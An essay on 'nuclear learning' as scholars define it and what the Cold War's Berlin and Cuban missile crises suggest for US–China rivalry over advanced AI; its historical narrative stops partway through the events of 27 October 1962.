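# Nuclear learning: what the Cold War crises teach about rivalry over AI

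## What nuclear learning means

Nuclear learning occurs when study or experience changes a state's beliefs about nuclear weapons, and those new beliefs change its policy. Scholars developed the idea to make sense of the Cold War. In 1945 nobody in Washington or Moscow knew how two hostile states with atomic bombs ought to behave towards each other. By the 1970s the two governments had a hotline between their capitals, treaties on nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons, and an unwritten rule against fighting each other directly. These habits took decades to form, and in that time the two states went through several dangerous crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. The United States and China are now rivals over advanced AI. Could they form similar habits of restraint, and would they have the time?

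The lessons of the Cold War crises for rivalry over AI depend on what the superpowers actually learned, which is hard to judge without a definition of "learning" strict enough that a state could fail to meet it.

### Means and goals

The best-known version of the idea comes from the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye's *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987). Most accounts of the superpowers at the time were Realist, meaning that they explained what states do by their power and interests. Nye thought Realism explained a good deal but could not easily account for how new knowledge changes what a government thinks its interests are. He distinguished simple learning, in which new information changes the means a state uses but not its goals, from complex learning, in which it leads the state to change its goals or their order of priority.

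An episode in the notes to Nye's article fits simple learning, because the US Air Force changed its method without changing its goal. The Air Force wanted to put missiles on trains and had to decide whether it could safely keep the trains in garrison. After watching the Soviet Union do so with its new SS-24 missile, it concluded that it probably could.

A clear case of complex learning is harder to find. The usual candidate is Nikita Khrushchev. *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye, 2011) includes his recollection of becoming Soviet party leader and learning the facts about nuclear power. Khrushchev said he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons". If that is what happened, he had come to rank avoiding nuclear war above winning one. But this is a politician's flattering account of himself, and he added that the country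 must still be prepared.

A leader might reach Khrushchev's conclusion because of the logic of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making clear beforehand what the attacker would suffer in return. Between nuclear states, deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that keeps all its bombers and missiles in the open tempts an enemy to destroy them on the ground. It also has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses them. Missiles on submarines or in hardened silos weaken both temptations, because enough of them would survive to devastate the attacker. Nye recounts that Bernard Brodie and other American strategists had worked out the core of this by 1946. They saw that a larger arsenal would not guarantee an advantage and that a state needed to protect the force it would use to strike back. Once both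 sides have such a force, neither can win a nuclear war in any useful sense. But the threat of mutual destruction was never believable as an answer to minor disputes, and it was only partly believable as a defence of allies and of exposed positions such as West Berlin.

Nye's 1987 article looked for learning in five areas of the nuclear relationship and found different amounts in each. The 2011 article fills in much of what happened:

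- Destructive power. Weapons tests and modelling, above all after the invention of the hydrogen bomb, made both governments aware that nuclear war would be destructive beyond precedent.
- Control problems. False alarms and accidents gave both sides reason to worry about command of their own weapons and about escalation. The hotline followed, and in the early 1970s agreements on accidents and on incidents at sea.
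- Proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. Both powers gradually stopped believing that they could share nuclear technology and expect it to stay peaceful. They began to cooperate on this in the mid-1960s.
- Arms race stability, or whether each side's weapons programme drives the other to build more. Both came to see the race as costly and risky.
- Force structure: which weapons a state needs in order to deter, and how it should base them. On this and on the arms race, negotiated agreements waited until the third decade of the nuclear age.

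Leaders on each side did much of this learning separately. Churchill and Khrushchev arrived at similar views of the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s without any joint study, but it was 1985 before Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared together that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Nye puts the lag between parallel beliefs and formal cooperation at more than two decades. That is slightly too long if the hotline and the test ban of 1963 count as formal cooperation, but the lag still suggests that agreement about a danger may not quickly lead to a formal agreement.

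Learning can produce a security regime, a set of rules and expectations, sometimes tacit, that restrains rivals in one area of their military relations. Doğan's *Explaining the Long Peace* describes the dispute over whether Washington and Moscow ever had one. The political scientist Robert Jervis set four conditions. The great powers must want a regime; each must believe that the others also value mutual security; no major state may think that expansion is its best protection; and all must see war, and pursuing security alone, as costly. Jervis doubted that the superpowers qualified, because narrow and fairly short-run self-interest, such as avoiding a suicidal war, could explain most of their restraint without any shared rules.

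Nye answered that the relationship should be examined issue by issue rather than as a whole. He saw it as "a patchwork quilt or a mosaic of subissues", with real rules in some patches and none in others. This is surely the better approach, but it does not answer Jervis's objection, since the rules on a single issue might also reflect nothing more than self-interest. Nye also thought that learning can create regimes and that regimes can promote more learning. Soviet military leaders, for example, entered the arms talks of the 1970s with little understanding of American institutions or the role of Congress, and the talks helped to produce a more sophisticated generation of younger officers.

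### Facts and inferences

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known optimist about the spread of nuclear weapons, argued that their destructive power is so obvious that any leader who has them will become cautious. On that view, leaders have little to learn. Jeffrey Knopf disagrees in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), restating an argument from a 2012 article. He argues that nobody is born knowing what a nuclear weapon does or which actions make its use more likely, so leaders have to learn both.

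Knopf distinguishes factual learning, about the physical effects of the weapons, from inferential learning, about what those effects imply for policy. People with the same facts can draw completely different inferences. Some conclude that states must abolish the weapons, others that states should arrange their forces so that nobody gains by striking first, and others that superiority is worth having. The notes to Nye's 1987 article record such a split in 1965 between two Soviet officers who both knew the weapons' physical effects. General Talenskii wrote that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than the idea that thermonuclear war could still serve politics. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament".

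Neither of them could test his view, which is a lasting weakness of nuclear learning. In the early 1960s Alain Enthoven, a young civilian analyst at the Pentagon, said "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have" to end an argument over war plans.

Many scholars of foreign policy use "learning" more neutrally than people do in everyday speech, to cover wrong lessons as well as right ones. Jack Levy (1994) points out in *Learning and foreign policy* that the aim is to explain changes of policy, and that incorrect learning causes many of them. His examples include the "lessons of Munich", which Harry Truman invoked over Korea, Anthony Eden over Suez and Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam. In *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, Khan and Jacobs (2014) give the example of Pakistan's development of tactical nuclear weapons. This might count as correct simple learning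 for someone with a battlefield problem to solve, but it can count as a mistake for someone concerned with stability between India and Pakistan, because the weapons may make each side less secure.

In a 2012 article, Knopf let the choice of usage depend on the analyst's purpose. The neutral sense is safer here because learning can make matters worse. For example, two governments might study advanced AI with great care and both conclude that only speed will protect them.

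This is also why agreement between rivals is not enough by itself. Learning is shared when rivals learn the same lesson and each knows that the other has learned it. Knopf argues that the stability Waltz expected requires leaders in all the relevant states to draw similar inferences that put strategic stability first, and that even then accidents and miscalculation remain possible. One side can also learn without the other. Steven Weber, whose work Doğan draws on, held that Washington learned from the Cuban crisis how little nuclear superiority was worth, while Soviet planners went on assuming that the stronger side would prevail if war came.

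### How a lesson travels, and where it gets lost

Beliefs belong to people, so it is not obvious what it means for a state to have one. In practice, an individual's lesson becomes the state's when an organisation builds it into its routines. Khan and Jacobs mention standard operating procedures as one way of doing this, and these can stay in use after the person who saw the need for them has left.

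Suppose a president comes out of a crisis convinced that the country's war plans are reckless. In *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, Bar-Siman-Tov summarises Levy's account of what must happen before that belief changes what the government does. The president must first accept that the belief calls for a different policy. The next step is to build a consensus wide enough to overcome personal, institutional, political or economic obstacles. The government then has to put the new policy into practice, and the process can fail at any of these steps.

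Learning can be lost when an organisation has its own ideas. In 1957 Robert Sprague, a civilian investigating how vulnerable American nuclear forces were, spoke to Curtis LeMay, the general who ran Strategic Air Command. As Nye tells it, LeMay was not very worried about a surprise attack, because if he saw Soviet aircraft massing he would destroy them before they took off. Sprague protested that this was not national policy. "I don't care," LeMay replied. "It's my policy." Three years later, when President Eisenhower ordered a single integrated war plan, LeMay's old command produced one for a strike of 2,164 megatons that would have hit China as well as the Soviet Union. Civilian strategists had been theorising about limited nuclear options as a form of bargaining, but little of that had reached the plan.

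Learning can also fail when subordinates don't pass on what they know to their superiors. Lloyd Etheredge, whom Levy cites, studied why the US government did not learn from its failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. One reason he gave was that "subordinates were at personal risk if they told the truth".

A rival cannot observe a government's beliefs and has to guess at them from weapons, exercises and speeches, so a sincere proposal may look like a trick. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it as a ploy to preserve the American monopoly. A message that does arrive may not spread far within the other government. Early in the strategic arms talks, Soviet military leaders complained that the Americans kept discussing sensitive military information in front of the civilians on the Soviet delegation.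 Nye notes that this American habit widened communication within the Soviet side.

### What would count as evidence

Levy's article calls the subject a "conceptual minefield" in its subtitle, and Zaki, in *Policy Learning*, still finds too many overlapping types of learning and too little agreement on what they are. For the Cold War record, the most dangerous mistake is to assume that a change of policy proves that officials changed their beliefs. A government may grow more careful because it has a new leader, less money or a stronger opponent. Officials may also change their beliefs but be unable to change policy. Bar-Siman-Tov, following Levy, concludes that anyone who claims that new beliefs produced a new policy has to demonstrate it.

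Demonstrating learning would require records from before the crisis that show the old belief, and later records that show a different one and tie it to the crisis. Private papers are better evidence than speeches, since leaders often cite the lessons of history to promote a policy they already wanted. The new policy should follow from the new belief and be hard to explain by money, elections or the military balance. A policy that survives a change of leader suggests that the organisation learned as well. Demonstrating shared learning requires all of this evidence for both sides, plus some sign that each government knew what the other had concluded. Few Cold War episodes will meet the whole standard, but it helps in ranking them.

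A painful experience does not guarantee a lesson either. Bar-Siman-Tov observes that four Arab–Israeli wars between 1948 and 1970 failed to produce the learning that leads to a settlement, but that the 1973 war did, and that nobody is sure why. The losses may have been heavier, the leaders more sensitive to them, the outcome less decisive or the mediator more energetic. People who expect a crisis over AI to make governments act sensibly are relying on a process that scholars cannot explain with confidence even in retrospect.

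### The nuclear comparison in AI research

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that try to draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Some study the first years of the atomic age, when scientists and statesmen took plans for international control seriously. Others borrow from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters states from seeking dominance through superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks). A large group debates international institutions, especially an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The newest group looks at how governments regulate nuclear power plants at home.

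The familiar objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons are mostly sound. AI is software with uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. No event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that much of the literature does not depend on the two technologies being alike. The nuclear case provides concepts for describing rivalry and warnings about what fails, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because serious people once made similar ones. The point about warnings is the strongest, since working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI teaches something about AI. The borrowed concepts need more care, because speaking of deterrence, for example, assumes that both sides recognise what they are supposed to fear.

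One argument in the survey comes close to the idea of shared learning without using the term. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the failure of the Baruch Plan with the relative success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In their account, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

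Nye made the general case for this sort of comparison in 2011, writing about cyber security. He conceded that nuclear and cyber technology were vastly different, but thought it worth comparing how governments learn about them. Governments face a new technology with little evidence, their agencies draw different lessons at different speeds, commercial interests complicate security, and rivals begin from distrust. None of these difficulties is specific to nuclear technology. He judged that strategic thinking about cyberspace was about as old as nuclear thinking had been in 1960, but that its concepts were closer to the level of 1950.

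The defence applies fairly well to AI, though the pace of learning is a concern. Nye called nuclear learning "slow, halting, and incomplete". He could be fairly patient about cyber learning following the same course because he did not believe that cyber attacks threatened human existence. Many of the researchers in Hatz's survey turn to the nuclear case because they fear that AI might threaten human existence.

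## The Berlin crises, 1948 to 1961

In 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided Germany into four occupation zones and its capital, Berlin, into four sectors. The city lay deep inside the Soviet zone, which became East Germany in 1949. The three Western sectors became West Berlin, a city of more than two million people with small Western garrisons. All the roads, railways and air corridors that supplied it crossed Soviet-controlled territory.

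The West could not have held the city in a war, so Moscow could easily apply pressure there whenever it wanted something. But Berlin was also a problem for the East, because until August 1961 East Germans could cross into West Berlin and leave for good, and a great many skilled workers did. Trauschweizer (2006), in *Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie*, points out that Western officials entered East Berlin under an established procedure rather than a clear agreement. This made matters worse, since Washington did not recognise East Germany and an American who showed identity papers to an East German guard seemed to be conceding that state's authority.

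### The blockade and the airlift

Joint government of Germany had broken down before the first crisis. Botting (1985), in *From the Ruins of the Reich*, describes how the Soviet commander, Marshal Sokolovsky, declared on 20 March 1948 that the four-power Control Council was finished. The Western powers then introduced a new currency in their zones, and in June the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin.

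According to RAF100 Schools' *Britain and the Berlin Airlift 1948-49*, British military advisers thought the Western position was hopeless. They warned ministers that the Russians could squeeze the West out without firing a shot, so Britain and its allies would have to start any war themselves. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, first called for a military response but then chose to supply the city by air. The Allies began the airlift almost entirely to gain time for diplomacy. It was improvised, and History of Government's *Coal, Calories and Candy Bombers* (2018) stresses that for a long time nobody could be sure it would work. It delivered 2.3 million tons in fifteen months, according to the US Air Force History Support Office. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

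The West had held back from forcing its way along the road to Berlin, and the Soviet Union from shooting at the aircraft. Sebastian Cox, writing in the RAF's *Air Power Review*, notes that Moscow expected the airlift to fail and could not have stopped it without an act of war. The airlift therefore reversed the problem that had worried the British advisers, because the Soviet Union would now have to fire first.

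The United States also sent to Europe two groups of B-29s, the type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. Some went to Britain, and Air Combat Command's *B-29 deterring communist agression* credits them with helping to deter an attack. These bombers probably could not deliver an atomic bomb. An early history of Strategic Air Command at the National Security Archive lists only one unit with atomic capability, the 509th Composite Group at Roswell, New Mexico, and the B-29 that Air Combat Command shows at an English base had come from Ellsworth, South Dakota.

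The two governments had avoided a war, but they had arguably not learned a rule from this. No one had written down what each side could do next time, and Americans disagreed about what the airlift had proved. Clay came away sure that the Soviets would back down if the West stood firm. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow when the next crisis began, deplored all talk of another airlift. In a cable that Alpha History reprints, he argued that the Soviets would be encouraged to push ahead if they thought the West would settle for one.

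### Khrushchev's deadline

In November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev demanded a German peace treaty and the conversion of West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". If the West did not agree within six months, he said, he would sign a separate treaty with East Germany and hand it control of the routes to the city.

In *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, Zubok (1993) used newly opened Soviet archives to study Khrushchev's aims. Khrushchev feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and absorb East Germany. He had also just seen Washington, under pressure over some small islands off the Chinese coast, fall back on something like a two-Chinas policy, and he seems to have hoped that similar pressure would make it accept two Germanys. Zubok judges the ultimatum to have been "ninety percent improvisation". The Soviet foreign minister did not draft the treaties Khrushchev was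 threatening to sign until Christmas Eve, a month or more after the threat.

Khrushchev also undercut his own threat in private. Soon after the ultimatum, a KGB officer in Washington, Yuri Gvozdev, passed a note to Vice-President Nixon saying there would be no war over Berlin. Khrushchev wanted a meeting with President Eisenhower, and he got one at Camp David in September 1959, where he put off the deadline.

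The next meeting was to be a four-power summit in Paris in May 1960. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and Khrushchev wrecked the summit. Thompson was furious. The National Security Archive's *Tommy Thompson Kremlinologist* (2018) records that officials had told him the flights had been cancelled. The U-2 incident may have spared Khrushchev a different embarrassment. Zubok found that the KGB had obtained Western summit papers showing that Eisenhower had nothing new to offer on Germany.

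Khrushchev could have signed his separate treaty then, but he did not. That November, he told the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, that signing would have made it look as if they had broken up the summit on purpose. He promised to find a way to gradually crowd the Western powers out of West Berlin, "but without war".

### Vienna and the Wall

Thompson had seen Khrushchev and Eisenhower get on well at Camp David, and he encouraged the new president, John F. Kennedy, to meet Khrushchev too. A week before the meeting, he warned in the National Security Archive's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1961) against taking a completely negative stand, because Khrushchev had committed so much personal prestige to some action on Berlin.

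Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961. Kennedy proposed that both powers accept the status quo everywhere. Khrushchev took this as a retreat, since Eisenhower had at least conceded that the situation in West Berlin was abnormal. Kennedy left visibly shaken after Khrushchev had spoken repeatedly of war and the Soviet side had handed over a paper that the CIA's *Berlin Crisis Chronology* (1961) calls an ultimatum.

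Kennedy answered in a speech on 25 July, announcing a military build-up and saying what the United States would defend. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later listed this in an interview at the National Security Archive as the Western presence in West Berlin, access to it and its political rights. In the speech, Kennedy did not treat wider Western rights in the whole city as a matter of war and peace, and Bundy said this was deliberate.

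Zubok's transcripts suggest that Khrushchev acted on a crude impression of Kennedy and the United States rather than on the omission. In early August he told the leaders of the Soviet bloc that Kennedy had "declared war on us". He described the United States as a barely governed state whose president was too lightweight to control it, and he spoke almost fondly of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who had gone to the brink but could be trusted not to leap over it.

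Zubok thinks this alarm turned Khrushchev towards closing the border inside Berlin, which Ulbricht had been urging for months. A CIA historian, drawing on Hope Harrison's research, goes further and calls the Wall almost wholly an East German project. Either way, the plan needed Soviet consent, and it left alone everything that Kennedy had promised to defend. East German police and construction workers began closing the border on 13 August. The West protested but did nothing to stop them, and Kennedy reportedly said that "a wall is a hell of a lot better than a war."

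### Sixteen hours at Checkpoint Charlie

Kennedy sent Clay back to Berlin in September as his special representative, to reassure the city. Clay wanted to prove that the Soviets, not Ulbricht's government, were in charge in the East, and he was willing to provoke a crisis to do it. According to Trauschweizer, none of the American diplomats and commanders knew for certain what Clay was authorised to do. He had a replica of a stretch of the Wall built so that soldiers could practise tearing it down. Soviet intelligence found out about the replica before the American army commander in Europe did.

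On the evening of 22 October the senior American diplomat in Berlin, Allan Lightner, set out with his wife for the opera in East Berlin. East German police at the Friedrichstrasse crossing, known as Checkpoint Charlie, asked for his papers, and he refused. According to Stiftung Berliner Mauer's *Theater of the Cold War*, Lightner went through after nearly two hours with an escort of two jeeps and eight armed military policemen. The convoy then drove back and crossed again, until on the third trip nobody stopped it.

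Similar refusals and escorts followed. On 25 October ten American tanks arrived, and the next day Clay proposed a raid into East Berlin that would knock down parts of the Wall on the way out. After consulting Kennedy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the proposal in *193. Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission at Berlin*. Rusk wrote that Washington had "long since decided" that entry into East Berlin was not a vital interest worth defending by force.

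Soviet tanks reached the line on 27 October. By shortly after six that evening, ten tanks on each side faced each other less than a hundred yards apart. Fred Kempe, writing for the Atlantic Council, says that roughly two dozen more waited nearby, and that the Soviet crews wore unmarked black uniforms and had covered their tanks' national markings. One American tank commander worried that a nervous soldier might fire or a driver might step on the accelerator by accident. A week earlier, Kennedy had approved a plan in case the Soviets blocked access to West Berlin. It began with a platoon and escalated through an economic embargo and division-sized attacks into East Germany to the selective use of nuclear weapons.

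According to a National Security Archive caption, Moscow had mistakenly concluded that the Americans meant to break through the Wall. The mistake was understandable, since Clay had trained men to do it and had asked for permission the day before, and the Soviets could not know that Rusk had refused.

Kennedy spoke to Clay by telephone around midnight, Berlin time, and told him not to lose his nerve. Clay replied that he was more worried about the nerves of people in Washington. Meanwhile the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, was dealing with Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who worked under cover at the embassy in Washington. The Soviet tanks began to leave at about half past ten the next morning, after a standoff of some sixteen hours, and the American tanks followed within half an hour. According to the trade magazine Defense Media Network, the withdrawal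 began with one Soviet tank backing up five metres and one American tank doing the same.

Nobody can say exactly what the two governments agreed. Kempe explains in the Atlantic Council's *Thinking Global* that Robert Kennedy took no notes at his meetings with Bolshakov and reported to his brother only by word of mouth. Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, remembered a request that the Soviets remove their tanks within twenty-four hours. In the historian Lawrence Freedman's account, which Weapons and Warfare reposts, the message offered a trade in which the American tanks would leave if the Soviet tanks did. Zubok writes that Khrushchev made the first approach. A trade seems most likely, because the United States then stopped its armed escorts and the East Germans kept demanding identification.

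### What each side took from it

People usually draw three lessons from these events. Each side learned what the other would fight for without being told outright, each left its opponent a way to retreat, and private channels achieved what public diplomacy could not.

The lesson about limits looks sound, but Kennedy did not learn it at Checkpoint Charlie. Bundy's account of the July speech and Rusk's telegram both show that the White House had settled what mattered in Berlin before any tanks faced each other. Trauschweizer thinks Kennedy instead learned from the standoff that he could confront the Soviets without sliding automatically into a shooting war. That is simple learning, since the goal of keeping West Berlin stayed the same. The lesson is not obviously safe, because a president who believes it might take more risks. Kennedy took fewer, deciding against further provocations, and the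 Americans settled for making Soviet officials show their papers too.

Some evidence suggests that Washington had prepared a way out in advance. The State Department's *198. Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1961) refers to terms, drafted by 26 October, on which Americans in civilian dress would show identity documents. But secrecy, which made retreat easier, also hid the reason for it. Raymond Garthoff, then a State Department official, recalled in an interview at the National Security Archive that from the American standpoint "we had faced them down". Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he had pulled back first, confident that the Americans would follow. Garthoff and his colleagues learned of Kennedy's private message only many years later, and until then officials could wrongly believe that firmness alone had worked.

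Khrushchev had been using private channels since 1958. The Kennedy–Bolshakov meetings had been just as frequent before Vienna and before the Wall, but they prevented neither. They helped in October because both leaders already wanted to stop.

The best evidence of a changed belief is on the Soviet side. In April 1961 Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that no Western statesman would be idiotic enough to start a war over a peace treaty. In August he privately told his allies that the Americans might do so: "War is also possible. They can unleash it." He then dropped the separate treaty, which had been the point of the ultimatum. This nearly meets the standard of proof for learning. It falls short because Khrushchev needed to explain to those allies why he was settling for less, and because Zubok gives a second cause for the retreat, Khrushchev's decision that autumn to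 stop competing with China for a reputation for toughness.

### Did Khrushchev learn that pressure pays?

Others think Berlin taught Khrushchev nearly the opposite. After three years of threats, he had the Wall and Kennedy had accepted it. In the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961*, Kempe, who thinks Berlin led to Cuba, describes Khrushchev celebrating a triumph at the Communist Party Congress in October 1961. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, heard from a colleague that Khrushchev had come home from Vienna thinking Kennedy was a "boy" who would give way under pressure. Shevchenko says in his memoir, published in Time as *Breaking with Moscow*, that the Wall crisis confirmed this view. On this reading, Khrushchev was testing Kennedy again when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

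Zubok rejects the link, arguing that the Wall gave Khrushchev what he needed in Berlin, so he had no reason to go to Cuba for it. He also shows Khrushchev restraining his ally Ulbricht. When Ulbricht hinted in May 1962 that he would not take responsibility for trouble at the Wall, the Soviet leadership instructed its ambassador to warn him that he must clear any action on West Berlin with Moscow. During the Cuban crisis, when a Soviet deputy foreign minister suggested a move against West Berlin, Khrushchev sharply refused.

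Zubok acknowledged that the minutes of the top Soviet leadership were still closed to him. Some have since come out, and they do not entirely support his account. The Wilson Center's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962) covers a meeting on 1 July 1962, at which the leadership reviewed the timetable for shipments to Cuba and discussed West Berlin for the first time in months. Khrushchev was plainly not content with the Wall, since he and his colleagues wanted the Western powers to halve their garrisons and put the rest under the United Nations flag, with UN troops replacing them within two years.

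One agenda does not prove that the missiles were meant to win Berlin, though. The notes describe raising Germany at the United Nations as "the path of creating tensions", apparently as an objection, and Shevchenko's evidence is second-hand, from a defector's memoir. The most likely conclusion is narrower, and no document states it. Khrushchev had failed for three years to get a treaty by announcing deadlines, and had then got a wall overnight by preparing it in secret. That experience could have made him both more afraid of open brinkmanship and more hopeful about surprise.

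*Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate thesis, compares several explanations of Khrushchev's behaviour between 1955 and 1963, including the nuclear balance, Soviet politics and the quarrel with China. It concludes that leaders are most likely to revise their beliefs after one overwhelming event, and that for Khrushchev this event was the Cuban missile crisis. If that is right, the Berlin crises did not change his beliefs very much.

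### Thirteen years

The Soviet Union closed the roads to West Berlin in June 1948, and the tanks left Checkpoint Charlie in October 1961. Between those dates, under two Soviet leaders and three American presidents, the two powers fought over much the same question of how the West could stay in Berlin and on what terms. The dispute lasted partly because the leaders changed, and Kennedy and Khrushchev each had to find out for themselves how far the other would go. It also lasted because refugees kept leaving through the open border until the Wall stopped them. The Wall may have done as much as learning to bring about the calm that followed.

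Tensions continued in February 1962, when the Soviets announced temporary closures of the air corridors to Berlin for military exercises. Clay wanted fighters to escort the airliners, but Kennedy refused. In the end, Western aircraft kept flying but stayed above 10,000 feet. Clay left Berlin in May. Rusk, who had first dealt with the blockade as a State Department official in 1948, recalled in an interview at the Digital Library of Georgia that the Berlin question occupied him well into 1963, although the Cuban missile crisis had made it somewhat less intense.

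## The Cuban missile crisis and the agreements of 1963

In May 1962, seven months after the tanks left Checkpoint Charlie, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Fidel Castro had taken power there in 1959, and in April 1961 the United States had backed an invasion at the Bay of Pigs to remove him. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, but it had hundreds of shorter-range ones that could reach it from Cuba. In a review of the scholarship, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Morgan (2023) ranks narrowing the nuclear gap with the United States and protecting Castro as Khrushchev's two strongest motives. Kennedy at first suspected that the motive was Berlin, but few explanations now include it.

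Khrushchev also resented the fifteen American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. He reasoned that if he had to live with those, Kennedy would have to live with Soviet missiles in Cuba. Several aides and Cuban officials urged him to announce a defence pact, but he shipped the missiles in secret. The secrecy made their discovery far more alarming than an announcement would have been.

### Discovery and quarantine

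American U-2 spy planes might have found the missiles in mid-September. But a U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, and China had shot down a Taiwanese one on 8 September, so a small group under Bundy stopped flights over the middle of Cuba for five weeks, just as the missiles were arriving. On 19 September, CIA analysts judged in an estimate that such a deployment would break with Soviet policy. They had missed a January 1961 intelligence report concluding that Moscow had already stationed missiles in East Germany.

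A U-2 finally photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and Bundy told Kennedy two days later. Kennedy at first favoured an air strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, wanted a strike followed by an invasion. LeMay, by now one of the chiefs, told the president that a blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". But the general who would have commanded the air strike said that even a large one would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles. The strike would also certainly have killed Russians.

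Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on television on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine", because in law a blockade implied a state of war. He meant it to pressure Khrushchev while leaving him time to think, and an air strike would still be possible afterwards. The sociologist David Gibson studied the White House tapes and found, according to Morgan, that nobody could explain how stopping ships would by itself remove missiles already in Cuba.

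The American military then raised its alert level to DEFCON 3, on a scale where 1 means war, and later to DEFCON 2, the highest level short of war (Office of the Historian, *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*). Toton and Scouras (2019) report in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* that Strategic Air Command increased its flights of nuclear-armed B-52 bombers from 12 a day to 66. Each bomber carried three or four thermonuclear weapons.

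Soviet ships were more than 500 nautical miles from the quarantine line when they turned back, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). The popular story that they came eyeball to eyeball with American ships at the line is false. Khrushchev had given the order to turn back before he sent Kennedy a defiant letter on 24 October. Kennedy concluded from the letter that the ships were coming through, and braced for a clash that Khrushchev had already decided to avoid.

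### Two letters and a secret trade

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote again, in a long and emotional letter that offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second, more businesslike letter, which also demanded that the United States remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Scholars are now sure that Khrushchev wrote both letters, though for years people assumed that his colleagues had written the second to toughen his terms. According to Morgan, soon after sending the first letter, Khrushchev read a translation of a Walter Lippmann column that suggested swapping the two sets of missiles, and decided he could get more.

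Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to answer only the first letter. Kennedy kept returning to the trade, since the Jupiters were obsolete and Khrushchev needed something he could present as a win. In his formal reply that evening, Kennedy promised only not to invade Cuba. After the meeting, he told his brother Robert and seven others that he would also give up the Jupiters, and swore them to secrecy.

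Robert Kennedy took the offer to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and asked for an answer within a day. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* records Robert Kennedy's warning that some of the generals were "itching for a fight" and that the situation might get out of control. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday 28 October. Two days later, according to another Dobrynin telegram (1962), Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding on Turkey, provided that nobody connected it with Cuba.

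The quarantine lasted until 20 November, when Khrushchev agreed to take his bombers out of Cuba as well. The United States removed the Jupiters from Turkey in April 1963. The Office of the Historian says Washington was planning to remove them anyway, but Kennedy had let work on the launch sites go ahead after the 1961 Vienna summit because cancelling them might have looked weak. Giving up the missiles made little military difference, but it was a real political concession, and Defense Secretary McNamara and Rusk denied for years that there had been a deal.

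### 27 October

Neither leader ordered any of the three most dangerous events of that Saturday.

The first was the loss of a U-2 over eastern Cuba. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on the planes, but the crew of an anti-aircraft battery feared that the U-2's photographs would guide an imminent invasion. They called headquarters. The commander, General Pliyev, was out, and his deputy gave permission to fire. The missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy had said he would respond to such an attack by striking the battery responsible, but he held back because a settlement seemed close. No one in Washington could understand why Moscow would shoot down a plane while offering a deal. The Soviet defence minister later called the decision "too hasty" but punished no one.

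Within about an hour, a second U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Captain Charles Maultsby had flown from Alaska toward the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. The journalist Michael Dobbs reconstructed the flight from government records and Maultsby's unpublished journals. According to Dobbs (2008), the northern lights made it hard for Maultsby to take bearings from the stars, and he crossed the Soviet coast at 11:59 a.m. Washington time, more than a thousand miles off course. At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down.

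Strategic Air Command could track both Maultsby and the Soviet fighters by listening to Soviet air defence signals, but it could not tell him where he was without revealing this ability. Navigators instead worked out his position from the stars he could see and the fact that he could not see the sunrise. The two American F-102 fighters that went up to escort him home carried nuclear weapons.

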